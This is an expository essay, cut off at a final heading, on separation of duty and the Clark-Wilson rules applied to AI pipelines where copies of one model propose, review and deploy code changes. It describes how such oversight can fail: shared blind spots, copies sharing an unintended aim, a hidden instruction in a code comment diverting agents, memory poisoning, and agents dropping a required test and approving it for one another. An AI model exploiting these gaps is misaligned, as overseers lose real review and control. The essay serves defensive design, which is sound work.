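# Separation of duty when one AI system fills several oversight roles

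## What is separation of duty, and what changes when one AI system fills several roles?

Separation of duty is the rule that no single party may complete a sensitive task alone. Accountants, who also call it segregation of duties, relied on it for centuries before computer scientists adopted it, and banks and armed forces know it as the two-man rule. The standard example is purchasing fraud. An employee who orders a company's goods, confirms their arrival and authorises payment can set up a fictitious company, order goods from it, confirm a delivery that never took place and send it the money. The records will match because one person filled in all of them. If three people do the three jobs, the employee placing the order would need a warehouse clerk, who has no share in the proceeds, to sign for goods that never arrived.

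Separation of duty requires two or more different people to be responsible for completing a task or a set of related tasks (Simon and Zurko, *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, 1997). Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, generalise this to require at least k different users for a task with n steps, where k is no larger than n. They apply the rule to purchasing, following the 1987 paper in which David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duty one of two main mechanisms of commercial computer security. Purchasing has four steps: ordering the goods and recording the order; recording the invoice and checking it against the order; verifying that the goods have arrived and match the invoice; and authorising the payment.

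The company may not need four different people, because whoever places the order can usually also record the invoice without much danger. Li and colleagues therefore suggest requiring at least three people across the four steps and never letting the same person order and pay. The second rule is needed because one of the three employees could otherwise order and pay while the other two handled the steps in between. Later work turned policies of this kind into formal constraints that software can check.

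Separation of duty is meant to stop fraud and catch errors. To stop fraud, the second person has to be unwilling to go along with it, however observant they are. Simon and Zurko argue that if different people create and approve purchase orders, fraud takes a conspiracy of at least two, and the risk of exposure rises sharply. To catch errors, the second person has to notice what the first one missed, so an honest reviewer with the same blind spots as the author is little use.

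In computing, the idea goes back to 1973, when the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out the relevance to computers of an older principle, that a lock that needs two keys is more robust and more flexible than a lock that needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder credited him in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they called the principle "separation of privilege". Their examples of its earlier use are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two different people both give the correct command. Once the lock is in place, its owner can keep the keys apart and make distinct programs, organisations or individuals responsible for them, so that no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. Although this list includes programs, in 1975 there was little need to ask what makes two programs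 distinct.

### Collusion

Separation of duty does not protect against two people who agree to break the rules together, and such collusion is common among the frauds that come to light. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated in 143 countries and territories. Two or more people acted together in 49% of the cases. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two people and $324,000 with three or more.

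ACFE attributes part of that difference to groups being better able to get around controls. Large thefts may also require more people, and the medians are not enough to separate the two explanations. The 49% figure is not a failure rate for separation of duty, because the sample contains only discovered frauds and none that the rule prevented. Many of the accomplices were also outsiders, including vendors (29%) and customers (11%), while other employees made up 48%. A clerk who colludes with a supplier still has to get past the colleague who checks deliveries.

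Separation of duty makes fraud harder and riskier. A dishonest clerk has to find a partner, and the colleague they approach may refuse and report it. Tips exposed 43% of ACFE's cases, and employees supplied 55% of those tips, which suggests that the risk is real. Organisations can make collusion harder still through their choice of people. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, describe giving the separate tasks to individuals with different skills or divergent interests, so that they are less likely to collude. Clark and Wilson had suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that a would-be conspirator can't count on having the right partner.

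These measures assume that the parties are different people, each with something to lose. Some vocabulary is needed to see where that assumption enters a computer system and where it can stop holding without anyone noticing.

### Parties, principals and roles

Under the rule, a *party* is anyone whose honesty and judgement count as separate from everyone else's. If Maria orders a company's office supplies and Tomas pays the invoices, they are two parties.

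Computer systems identify parties only through accounts. A *principal* is an identity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions, such as the login "maria.k". Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the "unit of accountability" because logs record which principal took each action. A *permission* is an approval to perform an operation on an object, such as creating a purchase order. A *role* is a named set of permissions that an administrator can assign to principals. For example, the role "purchasing clerk" might include permissions to create orders and read the supplier list. A *session* is a period in which a principal has certain roles switched on. If Maria holds both the "purchasing clerk" and "budget reader" roles, she can leave "budget reader" off during a session in which she only creates orders.

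Parties and principals can fail to match in two ways. Several people may share one principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder call a protection group. If a whole night shift uses one login, for example, the log shows fewer parties than there are. Or one person may hold several principals, and the log shows too many parties. The second mismatch is the one that defeats separation of duty. If Maria also has the login "m.kovacs", which is allowed to authorise payments, she can order and pay under two names without the system detecting a problem.

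In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) warn that separation breaks down if one individual has two or more user identifiers, so identifiers and human beings must correspond one to one. The software cannot guarantee this. It depends on what they call external discipline in handing out identifiers, which in practice means a personnel office that knows who each person is. Simon and Zurko add a way for administrators to group all the principals that belong to one user because, they argue, duties must be separate between users and not merely between principals.

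In both role-based access control papers, a "user" is a human being. Sandhu and colleagues mention that the concept could extend to intelligent autonomous agents such as robots, but they leave that extension out for simplicity, as Ferraiolo and colleagues did five years later. The choice was reasonable at the time, but it is not obvious how the one-to-one rule applies to software that makes its own judgements.

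In an AI system, a *model* is one set of trained weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the system responds. It is still one model when many copies are running, as when a retailer uses it for both its help desk and its stock forecasts. An *instance* is one running copy with its own context, such as the copy handling one customer's late parcel. The *context* is the text available to the instance when it answers, including its own earlier turns. In the parcel example, that would be the customer's messages, the replies so far and the tracking record.

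### The running example: a code change

For example, a company might use AI agents to fix its supplier-payment software, which hangs on some payments because the bank's computer is slow to reply. AI agents are model instances with tools that let them act as well as write. One agent, with the account "dev-agent", writes a code change that makes the software send a payment again if the bank has not replied within ten seconds. A second instance of the same model, with the account "review-agent", reads the change and approves or rejects it. A third instance, with the account "release-agent", merges an approved change into the main codebase and deploys it for live use.

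The three jobs recur wherever AI systems oversee work. The *proposer* drafts an action, the *reviewer* judges it, and the *enforcer* carries it out or blocks it.

| Account | Role | What the account may do | Weights behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| dev-agent | Proposer | Write a change and submit it | Model A |
| review-agent | Reviewer | Approve or reject a submitted change | Model A |
| release-agent | Enforcer | Merge and deploy an approved change, or block it | Model A |

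The company's account list contains the first three columns. An auditor who checks it finds three principals with one role each, and no account that can both write and approve a change. The log gives a different name for each step, so three parties appear to have taken part. But the same model weights were used to write the change, judge it sound and decide to release it. A list of accounts and permissions doesn't need to include the column that would show this.

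The separate accounts are still worth having. A thief who steals dev-agent's password can submit changes but cannot deploy them, and an instance that strays from its task while writing code cannot directly reach the live system. In Needham's terms, the lock still needs more than one key, but it is now doubtful whether different parties hold the keys.

Two instances of one AI system differ somewhat from Maria with two logins, who remembers under one name what she did under the other and has the same motive under both. The instance behind review-agent starts with its own context, so it hasn't seen the notes of the instance that wrote the change unless someone passes them on. In that respect it resembles a colleague who comes to the work fresh. But the reviewer and the proposer have the same training, whereas two human colleagues would have had different teachers and different bad experiences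 with payment software. The usual advice to pick people with different skills and divergent interests doesn't obviously apply to copies, although the company can at least give each copy different instructions.

Whether the company complies with the one-to-one rule therefore depends on what counts as a user. If each instance is a user, the company complies. If the model is the user, the company has broken the rule and has a case of *role overlap*, in which one party fills two or more roles that were meant to be separate. This can happen without anyone cheating. A second identifier for the same person is usually an oversight or a deception, but an engineer can openly create three accounts for three AI instances for good security reasons.

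### Two questions

Whether the overlap does harm depends on whether the instances make the same mistakes. With the code change above, the software may pay a supplier twice, because a slow reply from the bank does not prove that the payment failed. A reviewer who notices this will stop the change, but a second instance of the model that overlooked the problem may overlook it too.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the proposer leaves a serious flaw in one change out of 20 and the reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to what the proposer finds hard, one change in 200 reaches the enforcer with an uncaught flaw. If the reviewer misses exactly the flaws that the proposer makes, the rate is one in 20 and the review catches nothing. A real pair of instances could fall anywhere between these rates, and the enforcer helps only if it catches something that the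 reviewer missed.

In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the double payment is an accident. The same doubt applies to the other two failures on their list, deception and breach of trust. An outsider could deceive the proposer by hiding a sentence in a code comment that persuades it to leave out a security check, and the reviewer reads the same comment. A breach of trust would occur if training had given the model an aim that its operators did not intend, and the reviewer would share that aim because it has the same weights as the proposer. A dishonest clerk has to approach a colleague and risk a refusal, but it is unclear whether instances with the same aim would have to communicate at all. A reviewer that is honest and generally competent could also go easy on work that resembles its own, which experiments can test.

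It may also be hard to tell from outside that the three accounts belong to one model. For human staff, a personnel file ties each login to a person, and an auditor who doubts the file can ask to meet Maria and Tomas. The agents have no such record unless someone logs which model weights produced each answer. Even the company may not know, because it could buy its coding agent and its review service from different suppliers, under different brand names, when both suppliers rent the same model from its developer.

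## What does the Clark-Wilson model require of an AI pipeline?

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, contains nine rules for keeping business data correct. Separate accounts and permissions satisfy only some of them. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with the findings of a workshop, where 38 specialists tested it, and a reply from Clark and Wilson.

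Clark was a computer scientist at MIT, and Wilson worked for the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They were responding to the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers, which focused on keeping information secret. They argued that a business usually cares more about stopping people from falsifying or damaging its records than about secrecy. Their rules became known as the Clark-Wilson model. Some readers preferred the word "framework", which also avoids confusion with AI models.

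### Internal and external consistency

The first of the paper's two mechanisms is the *well-formed transaction*, which lets users change data only through procedures designed to keep it correct. Clark and Wilson's example is double-entry bookkeeping. A clerk who records a cheque in the cash account must make a matching entry in accounts payable, so anyone who later balances the books will notice if either entry is missing. Young's university lecture *The Clark-Wilson Model* uses the example of a bank's daily total, where opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the funds on hand at closing. Such checks establish *internal consistency*, which means that the records agree with one another.

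The fraud with a fictitious supplier passes all of these checks but fails on *external consistency*, the agreement between records and the things they describe. Computers normally have no sensors to inspect a warehouse, so Clark and Wilson rely on their second mechanism, separation of duty, to check this agreement indirectly. If different people handle different parts of a purchase, the records should match reality unless some of them conspire. The warehouse clerk's signature is useful because the clerk has seen the delivery.

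AI agents often have no equivalent of the loading bay. In the code-change example, running the code and its tests checks internal consistency, but whether the bank had already accepted a payment before the software sent it again is a fact about the bank. If dev-agent and review-agent both work only from the code and its documentation, they have no information about that. Adding more reviewers working from the same material would not help, even if every reviewer were a different model. An agent that could send trial payments to the bank's test computer would be much closer to the warehouse clerk's position.

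Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) applies Clark and Wilson's principle to this problem in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*. Before an agent may deploy software, separate services must attest that the tests passed, that reviewers approved the change and that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each service signs its statement with its own key, so the agent cannot forge one. But a valid signature proves only which service made the statement, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the system must assume the statement is true. The example policy also requires at least two approvals, but as written, it would not stop two copies of one model from supplying both.

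Clark and Wilson recognised that their approach works best where there is an external reality to check against. They gave weather and election forecasts as hard cases, since nobody can check them until the day arrives. A reviewer's verdict that a change is safe to release is also partly a forecast, because the company will not know for certain until the software has dealt with real suppliers and a bank that responds slowly.

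### The parts of the framework

Clark and Wilson divide data into two classes. *Constrained data items* are data whose integrity the rules protect, such as a ledger. *Unconstrained data items* are all other data, including user input. *Transformation procedures* are the only programs that may change constrained data or turn unconstrained data into constrained data. *Integrity verification procedures* check that constrained data are in a valid state.

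Clark and Wilson had clerks and ledgers in mind, so applying these terms to AI agents requires interpretation. The following is one reasonable mapping.

| Element | In accounting | In the code-change example |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data | The ledger and stock records | The main codebase, the record of approvals and the log |
| Unconstrained data | Invoice details as a clerk types them | The change that dev-agent drafts and the verdict that review-agent writes |
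| Transformation procedure | Posting a payment to the ledger | Recording an approval; merging and deploying a change |
| Verification procedure | Balancing the books and counting the stock | Running the test suite; comparing payments with bank statements |

The workshop provides some precedent for treating model output as unconstrained data. Its auditing group pointed out that a new program is unconstrained data early in its life, and proposed that a trusted procedure should promote it to live use. Under that proposal, a program remains unconstrained data until it has gone through the procedure, whoever wrote it.

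The codebase is harder to classify because the company may have to treat the same file as constrained data when the computer runs it and as unconstrained data when an agent reads it. For the merge procedure, the codebase is constrained data, which only approved changes may alter. But OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security organisation, advises developers to treat all repository content, including comments and documentation, as untrusted input when an AI coding agent processes it. A code comment never runs, so it can pass every test and still contain an instruction that diverts the next agent to read it.

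If dev-agent's draft counts as unconstrained data because a model generated it, so does review-agent's verdict. A company would normally record a human officer's "approve" as an approval without further checks, but here it needs a procedure for deciding what it may conclude from the verdict.

### The nine rules

The rules come in two groups. Software can enforce the E rules in the same way for any application. The C rules require someone to certify that a particular application is sound, which is harder, and the framework is designed to minimize that work.

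| Rule | Requirement | In the code-change example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures confirm that all constrained data are valid when they run | Tests and audits must cover the codebase and its approval records |
| C2 | Every transformation procedure is certified to turn valid data into valid data | Someone must check the merge procedure |
| C3 | The permissions listed under E2 are certified to separate duties | Depends on who counts as a user |
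| C4 | Every transformation procedure writes enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what happened | The log may need the agent's context and weights as well as its account name |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in unconstrained data turns it into valid constrained data or rejects it | The merge must reject every bad change |
| E1 | Only certified procedures may change constrained data | No agent may edit the live code directly |
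| E2 | The system enforces a list of which user may run which procedure on which data | Account permissions do this |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a procedure | Each account has its own key |
| E4 | Only a person who may certify procedures can change the lists, and that person may not run what they certify | Depends on who counts as a person |

E1 and E2 are ordinary access control, and the company can satisfy them regardless of who or what operates its accounts. C2 is manageable if an engineer inspects the merge procedure. C4 is more demanding. A log entry that reads "review-agent approved" shows what happened to the code, but reconstructing why a model approved it would require the model's input and the version of its weights. If the company reads C4 that strictly, its log will also identify the model behind each account, which its account list does not.

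C5 is the first serious obstacle because it requires the procedure to handle every possible value of the unconstrained input correctly, if only by rejecting it. A program can do this for an invoice form by checking that the date exists, the amount is a number and the supplier is on file. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary piece of software will do what its owner wants. The company can therefore certify only something narrower, for example that the merge rejects any change that fails a test or lacks an approval. A wrong change that passes the tests will get through unless the reviewer objects, so C5 depends on the separation that C3 is meant to guarantee.

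### Does a valid system stay valid?

Together, the rules support an argument by induction that the data stay valid through any number of transactions. A verification procedure first confirms that the data are valid. After that, only transformation procedures can change them, and each one turns valid data into valid data. For the company, this would mean that a sound codebase stays sound however many changes are merged, provided the merge procedure was certified correctly.

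The workshop's group on assurance, whose report Earl Boebert wrote, strongly doubted that this argument would work outside very simple systems. Its main complaint was that "valid" could mean either that a transaction leaves the items it touches in good order or that it leaves the whole system in good order, and the first does not guarantee the second. If "valid" meant only that the books balance, users could corrupt the accounts in any way they liked as long as the totals still matched.

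Software changes can also work separately but fail together. Suppose one agent makes the software resend a payment message after ten seconds, which is harmless because the bank ignores repeated payments with the same reference number. Another agent later gives every message a new reference number to make messages easier to trace. Each change passes its own tests, but with both in place the bank pays the supplier twice. If a company certifies its merge procedure based on those tests, it has shown only that each change is valid by itself.

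Clark and Wilson's reply focused on why verification procedures are needed at all. In strict logic, a system could start with no data, and so no errors, and never need checking. In practice, companies balance their books every year even when their controls have been good throughout, because they don't entirely trust those controls. Clark and Wilson described this periodic check as another case of separation of duty, since anyone who wants to corrupt the data unnoticed must defeat both the transaction and the check.

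That depends on the check being independent, which Boebert's group also doubted. Its members expected programmers to write each internal check as a mirror image of the specification for the procedure being checked. They noted that most specification errors are omissions, so the extra safety might be an illusion. The criticism applies closely to an AI pipeline. If dev-agent also writes the tests and overlooks that the bank may have accepted a payment without replying, the tests will confirm that the software resends after ten seconds but will probably not include a case where the first payment went through. Having another instance of the same model write the tests may or may not help.

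A comparison with the bank's statement would catch the double payment, because the bank compiles its statement without using the company's code. Auditors do something similar when they ask a bank's customers to confirm their balances. The workshop's auditing group added that data become more doubtful the longer they go unchecked, and recommended reporting any check that doesn't happen on schedule. An agent pipeline that merges changes all day could make many changes between monthly statements, so the company would have to reconcile its payments much more often.

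### Who counts as a user?

C3 requires someone to certify that the list of permissions separates duties, which is easy if separate accounts are enough. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling the documents that AI agents rely on, requires each version's author and publisher to be different principals. The software interface that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so a misbehaving client program can't bypass it. The code-change pipeline would also satisfy the rule, since dev-agent writes and release-agent publishes.

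Clark and Wilson would probably not have accepted that as sufficient. "It is people who commit fraud, not processes or principals," they wrote in the reply that Katzke and Ruthberg printed, so the rules must be about people. On a literal reading, the person behind all three accounts is the engineer who set them up, so the pipeline breaks C3 whichever models it uses. If the company instead regards the agents as users, C3, like the one-to-one rule for identifiers, requires a choice between counting instances and counting models. The 1987 rules do not settle which to count, although their purpose gives a reason to be suspicious of copies.

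The reply also raised the question of how a computer could tell that two principals belong to the same person. Clark and Wilson's only answer was to apply separation of duty again, by requiring two people to register each user and tying every account to a unique identification of its owner. The workshop's group on identity wanted to forbid aliases within any one administration and told organisations to "find" each enrolled user periodically. For agents, the nearest equivalent would be for two employees to record which model weights each account uses, which they could do only if the supplier disclosed this.

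Some recent designs define independence by where a statement comes from. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which cites Clark and Wilson as an ancestor, a stored item gains authority only if at least two independent principals support it. These principals must use distinct authenticated channels or belong to distinct administrative domains. This makes it harder for one attacker to forge a second opinion by posing as many users, which is known as a Sybil attack. But two suppliers with separate channels may still rent the same model, so two genuine opinions may share a mistake.

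Certifying C3 also involves judging how strong a separation is. The workshop participants regarded separation as weak when two people do exactly the same thing, such as keying in the same figures. They preferred two people who reach the result by different, independent processes and whose motives conflict. By that standard, separation is weak when review-agent rereads the change dev-agent has just written, even if the two count as separate users. The company could strengthen it by having review-agent work out from the bank's documentation what the software should do, and only then look at the change. Conflicting motives are harder to arrange. Clark and Wilson thought a computer could check that the users in a transaction come from separate groups, but expected that people would have to judge whether their motives conflict.

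E3, the authentication rule, leaves the same question open. Each agent presents a valid key, and the system correctly verifies that the request comes from the account it names. The identity group listed four things that can identify a user: what the user knows, has, is or can do. An agent's key is something it knows or has, like a password or a badge. A fingerprint is part of what a user is, and an agent's closest equivalent is its weights. Checking the weights would give the same result for all three accounts. The pipeline therefore complies with E3 as an engineer would normally implement it, without establishing that three parties are present.

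### The certifier who may not execute

Role overlap most directly threatens the second half of E4, which Clark and Wilson called perhaps the most basic rule of separation. A person who may create or certify a transaction must not be allowed to execute it, at least on live data. Otherwise someone could write a fraudulent procedure, declare it sound and run it.

The merge is one of two procedures to consider in the code-change example. If a human engineer wrote and checked the merge procedure and release-agent only runs it, the company complies with E4 even if it counts all three agents as one party. This changes if the agents maintain the codebase that stores the merge settings, such as the list of required tests. Dev-agent can then propose dropping a test, review-agent can approve the proposal, and release-agent will run the altered procedure. If the model counts as the party, the same party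 has created, certified and executed that procedure.

The payment software is also a transformation procedure, since it changes the supplier accounts each time it runs. Model A writes and certifies the new version, which E4 allows as long as Model A has no authority to make payments. If the accounts department later uses an agent running on Model A to pay invoices, the company will be in breach under the model-as-party reading. The code pipeline will not have changed, so its auditors would have no particular reason to review it again.

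*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) formally analyses a similar arrangement by comparing two versions of a system in which an AI agent transfers money. Both have the same number of components, but in one a single domain controls the agent, the policy service that authorises the transfer and the boundary where the transfer takes effect. Whoever controls that domain can both authorise the transfer and carry it out, and the paper calls this a self-authorizing executor. Its test is based on who controls the credentials and updates, so it would not detect two separately controlled agents that share weights. The comparison does show why the number of components is a poor measure of the number of parties. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, likewise warns that separation degenerates into self-approval where agents can approve one another.

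An auditor gets little help from the formal part of the Clark-Wilson framework in finding such cases. A permission under E2 is a triple of user, procedure and data, for example release-agent, the merge procedure and the main codebase. Simon and Zurko point out that the model does not include the certifier's identity, so a security administrator has to remember who certified each procedure and make sure that person cannot run it. They add that administrators rarely redid the permission assignments, because the work was difficult and done by hand. Adding the certifier's name as a fourth entry would be simple, but for the agents it would help only if the entry identified the weights as well as the account. An engineer who learned the rules from Young's lecture might not look for the problem, because its list of eight rules leaves out E4.

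Clark and Wilson did not like depending so heavily on the administrator. They wrote that the most important further contribution would probably be to automate jobs such as registering users, validating procedures and setting up separation of duty. A capable AI model is an obvious candidate for that work, but if the company used Model A, the model would be certifying an arrangement meant to restrain its own copies.

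### Random selection and collusion

The framework assumes that the parties do not collude. Clark and Wilson noted that auditors routinely certify systems on that assumption, but they still considered separation of duty very effective in practice. They suggested choosing people at random so that "any proposed collusion is safe only by chance".

For example, if two of a company's 20 human reviewers would go along with a fraud, a dishonest proposer who is assigned a reviewer at random has a 10% chance of getting one of them. The chance of this happening five times in a row is one in 100,000. Approaching several reviewers beforehand would increase the proposer's risk of exposure.

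Randomly choosing one of 20 copies of a model to review a change can help only if the copies don't all share the same fault. If training gave the model an aim that would lead it to approve a harmful change, all 20 copies have that aim and the draw makes no difference. The same is true if every copy reads a hidden instruction in the change and is equally susceptible to it. But if the fault lies in one instance's context, for example because an outsider planted false notes in its memory, a random draw will usually pick an unaffected copy, provided that the instances don't share their memory.

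A second copy of the same model may also catch ordinary slips that the first missed, because copies do not always give the same answer. When Jing had three language models judge the same cases repeatedly, with the setting that should minimise randomness, repeated runs agreed only 49% to 71% of the time. But a flaw that the model almost never detects will get past nearly every copy.

The workshop considered other ways to strengthen separation. Two were to divide the work into smaller parts for more people and to rotate staff without warning. Both run into the same limit as random selection when the workers are copies of one model. A third was to reduce the total value exposed to any one worker, which works no matter how similar the workers are. If the company caps what the new software can pay out before someone reconciles the payments with the bank, the cap limits the loss even when every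 agent has made the same mistake.

### A working system that breaks the rules

Breaking a Clark-Wilson rule does not necessarily make a system unsafe. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to protect payment instructions. A clerk typed in an instruction and two authorising officers confirmed it. The device then calculated an eight-digit code, which the recipient used to check that the instruction was authentic and unaltered. Several thousand were in use, and auditors widely accepted them.

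The officers belong to two fixed teams, Green and Yellow, and an instruction cannot be fully authorised until one officer from each team confirms it. Each day, two managers together activate one or two officers per team, from a total of up to 12, which makes collusion harder. The device keeps a full log, as C4 requires. Opening the case to tamper with the procedures erases the device's memory, which satisfies E4.

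The RGL250 fails E3, however, because the clerks never identify themselves. The banks accepted this because the officers, who had to log in with passwords, were responsible for checking the clerks' work. Similarly, if two accountable people check every change an AI agent drafts against the bank's requirements, it could matter much less which model drafted the change or whether anyone authenticated that model. The arrangement works for the RGL250 because the officers are separate people who can be held responsible. If a company gave the officers' jobs to two copies of the drafting model, the drafter would still be unidentified, and no separate, accountable person would be checking its work.

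The manufacturer also suggested that a manager in a small branch could double as an authorising officer by having two identities on the device. Nash and Poland assumed that some banks had accepted this because nobody in a small branch could switch roles improperly without colleagues noticing. Those banks knew about the overlap and had people nearby to watch for abuse. In the code-change pipeline, perhaps nobody knows about the overlap, and nobody is there to notice abuse when three agents exchange messages at night.

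Nash and Poland's main criticism was that Clark and Wilson's paper implied too rigid a division of labour by assigning each user a fixed set of programs. In real offices, a supervisor may enter invoices when the clerks are busy, but the same supervisor never verifies an invoice and then authorises its payment. Nash and Poland proposed letting users do any job they are authorised for, as long as they have not already performed another transaction on the same item. This is one kind of dynamic constraint, and it requires the system to track individual users and items, which the full wording of E2 allows.

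Nash and Poland also warned against making the rule too strict. If only one authorised person is present over lunch and the system blocks them, staff will borrow each other's passwords. A company running an AI pipeline never has to wait for a colleague to return, because it can start another instance under another account within seconds. Every change can then have a proposer, a reviewer and an enforcer with no earlier involvement in it, and the pipeline will satisfy the rule as long as the system identifies users by account name.

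## How do static and dynamic constraints keep roles apart?

Nash and Poland's rule that nobody may work on the same item twice is a dynamic constraint, because software has to check what each user has already done. A company can also separate duties before any work begins, with static constraints on which roles and permissions each user may hold. Both kinds of constraint have gaps, and an automated pipeline can break the separation just by restarting an agent in a new role.

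### The k-out-of-n policy

Software can check permissions only if it has a record of who can do what, called the *state* of the access-control system. In Li and colleagues' version, the state records which users hold which roles and which roles carry which permissions. It also includes a *role hierarchy*, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it. If the manager's role sits above the clerk's, a manager can do everything a clerk can.

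A *k-out-of-n policy* lists the n permissions that a task requires and sets k, the smallest number of users who should be able to complete it together. The state is safe if no group of k − 1 users holds all n permissions between them. In symbols, for every choice of k − 1 users,

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

where perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u has through any role, including inherited ones.

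Li and colleagues turn the two purchasing rules into policies, with k = 3 for all four steps and k = 2 for ordering and paying. Their imaginary company has three employees:

| User | Roles | Resulting permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | Confirm delivery, authorise payment |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | Record the invoice, place orders |
| Carl | Engineering | Place orders |

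Nobody can both order and pay, so the company meets the two-person policy. But Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions, so they can complete a purchase without Carl, which violates the three-person policy. An auditor who looked at one employee at a time would miss this violation.

The code-change pipeline passes the same test, even with k = 3, if the company counts each account, rather than each model, as a user.

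### Mutually exclusive roles

A k-out-of-n policy is a goal, and administrators usually try to meet it by declaring some roles *mutually exclusive*, so that no user may hold two of them. More generally, they can forbid any user from holding t or more roles out of a set of m.

For the purchasing company, Li and colleagues propose three such constraints. No one may hold more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles, both Engineering and Finance, or both Quality and Finance. The first constraint is enough to enforce the three-person policy, because confirming the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment take three different people, whoever places the order. The other two prevent the same person from both ordering and paying. Under the first constraint, Alice would have to give up either Warehouse or Finance.

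Much of the literature calls the exclusion rule "static separation of duty". Li and colleagues object that this confuses the mechanism with the goal, which matters when permissions change. Suppose an administrator adds the ordering permission to the Finance role so that the finance team can buy its own software. Everyone in Finance can now order and pay, but a program that checks only the exclusions will report no problem because no one holds two excluded roles.

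Mutual exclusion can also fail when other roles carry the excluded role's permissions. Kuhn's *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* gives the example of a role Q that has two permissions and is closed to anyone in role P. If role R has one of Q's permissions and role S has the other, someone in P can join R and S and do everything Q allows. Kuhn proves that static exclusion prevents one person from completing a task if administrators split the task's permissions among exclusive roles and give those permissions to no other role.

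Another option is to define conflicts between permissions rather than roles. Ahn and Sandhu, in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, argue that this gives more assurance, because an administrator can put two conflicting permissions into one role by mistake or out of malice. A rule that nobody may hold both the ordering and payment permissions would have caught the change to the Finance role.

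Ahn and Sandhu also let administrators list *conflicting users*, such as members of one family. If a woman can prepare purchase orders, her brother cannot approve them. A company could also list accounts that run on the same model as conflicting users, if it decided to treat them as one party.

### Why the policy can be hard to check

Checking exclusions is quick because the software looks at one user's roles at a time. Checking the policy means looking at groups of users, and Li and colleagues prove that this problem is *coNP-complete*. Once someone names a group that violates the policy, the software can easily confirm the violation by combining the members' permissions. But nobody knows a quick method that can always rule out violations, and finding one would prove that P equals NP, which is an open question.

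The proof uses a known hard problem called set cover. For example, an agency might need to know whether ten of its translators, who each speak several languages, can cover 50 languages between them. This becomes a question about access control if each language is a permission, each translator is a user, and k is 11. Ten translators can then cover all the languages exactly when ten users together hold all the permissions, which violates the policy. A fast way to check every policy would therefore also solve every set-cover problem quickly.

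Enforcement is easy for k = 2, because the software only has to check whether any single user holds every permission. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, where this would take about 40,000 checks. A program that tried every combination of users would have to check about 800 million pairs for k = 3 and more than 10 trillion groups of three for k = 4.

A smarter program could often do much better. If a task needs only four permissions, a user can hold at most 16 combinations of them, so the program can group the 40,000 users by combination and compare the groups. The check becomes difficult when both k and the number of permissions are large, which is not the case in the purchasing example or the code-change pipeline.

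Anyone who uses exclusions instead still has to verify that they enforce the policy. Li and colleagues show that this check is also coNP-complete, even when each exclusion covers just two roles and the policy requires just two people. It is hard because a user may be able to get the same permission through several roles, which leaves many combinations to rule out. Li and colleagues found the result surprising and thought it cast doubt on an approach that others had used for years without question.

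The company needs to repeat this verification only when it changes the role hierarchy or the permissions attached to a role. When a new user joins, checking the exclusions is enough. This suits a company that starts and stops agents all day but rarely redefines their roles. A company with a small pipeline can also make every pair of roles mutually exclusive. Li and colleagues consider that too restrictive for many organisations, but three agent roles need only three exclusions.

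### Five variants

Simon and Zurko collected the forms of separation that earlier authors had described and added their own history-based form. The examples below follow their cases of bank tellers, purchase orders and cheques.

| Variant | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong exclusion | No one may ever hold both roles | Someone who can create purchase orders can never also have the role that approves them |
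| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles but not have both switched on at once | A bank employee leaves the teller role before entering the auditor role |
| Object-based | A person may use both roles, but not on the same item | An employee who took a deposit as a teller cannot audit that account |
| Operational | A person may hold several roles if together they do not cover a whole task | An employee can prepare and issue cheques but cannot have the role that approves them |
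| History-based | A person's roles may cover a whole task, but the person may not carry out every step on the same item | An employee creates some purchase orders and approves others, but never creates and approves the same one |

Strong exclusion is the static variant, and Simon and Zurko class the other four as dynamic. Like Nash and Poland, they consider strong exclusion too rigid for real organisations. The object-based rule can also be too strict, because it stops a person from taking a harmless second action on an item.

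The history-based rule is more flexible. In one of Simon and Zurko's examples, a purchase order needs a creator and two different approvers. After that, any member of either team may ship the order, including the person who created it, because three people have already been involved.

That flexibility could cause trouble in the code-change pipeline. The general history-based rule only stops one account from doing all three steps (writing, approving and deploying) for the same change, so an account could write and approve a change as long as another account deployed it. To prevent this, the company needs the more specific rule that Simon and Zurko use for purchase orders, which requires the approver to be someone other than the creator.

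Strong exclusion is easier with agents than with people, because a company that needs another reviewing agent can start one. *L3M* (2026), a design for the software that runs AI agents, builds several fixed splits into every system. For example, an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself.

*L3M* also describes optional arrangements. In one, an agent builds a program but cannot run it, and a second agent runs the program but cannot change it. The second agent receives the program by its digest, a short code computed from the program's exact contents, so nobody can swap in a different version unnoticed. This protects the handover but does not test the program's quality.

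### Histories and the supervisor problem

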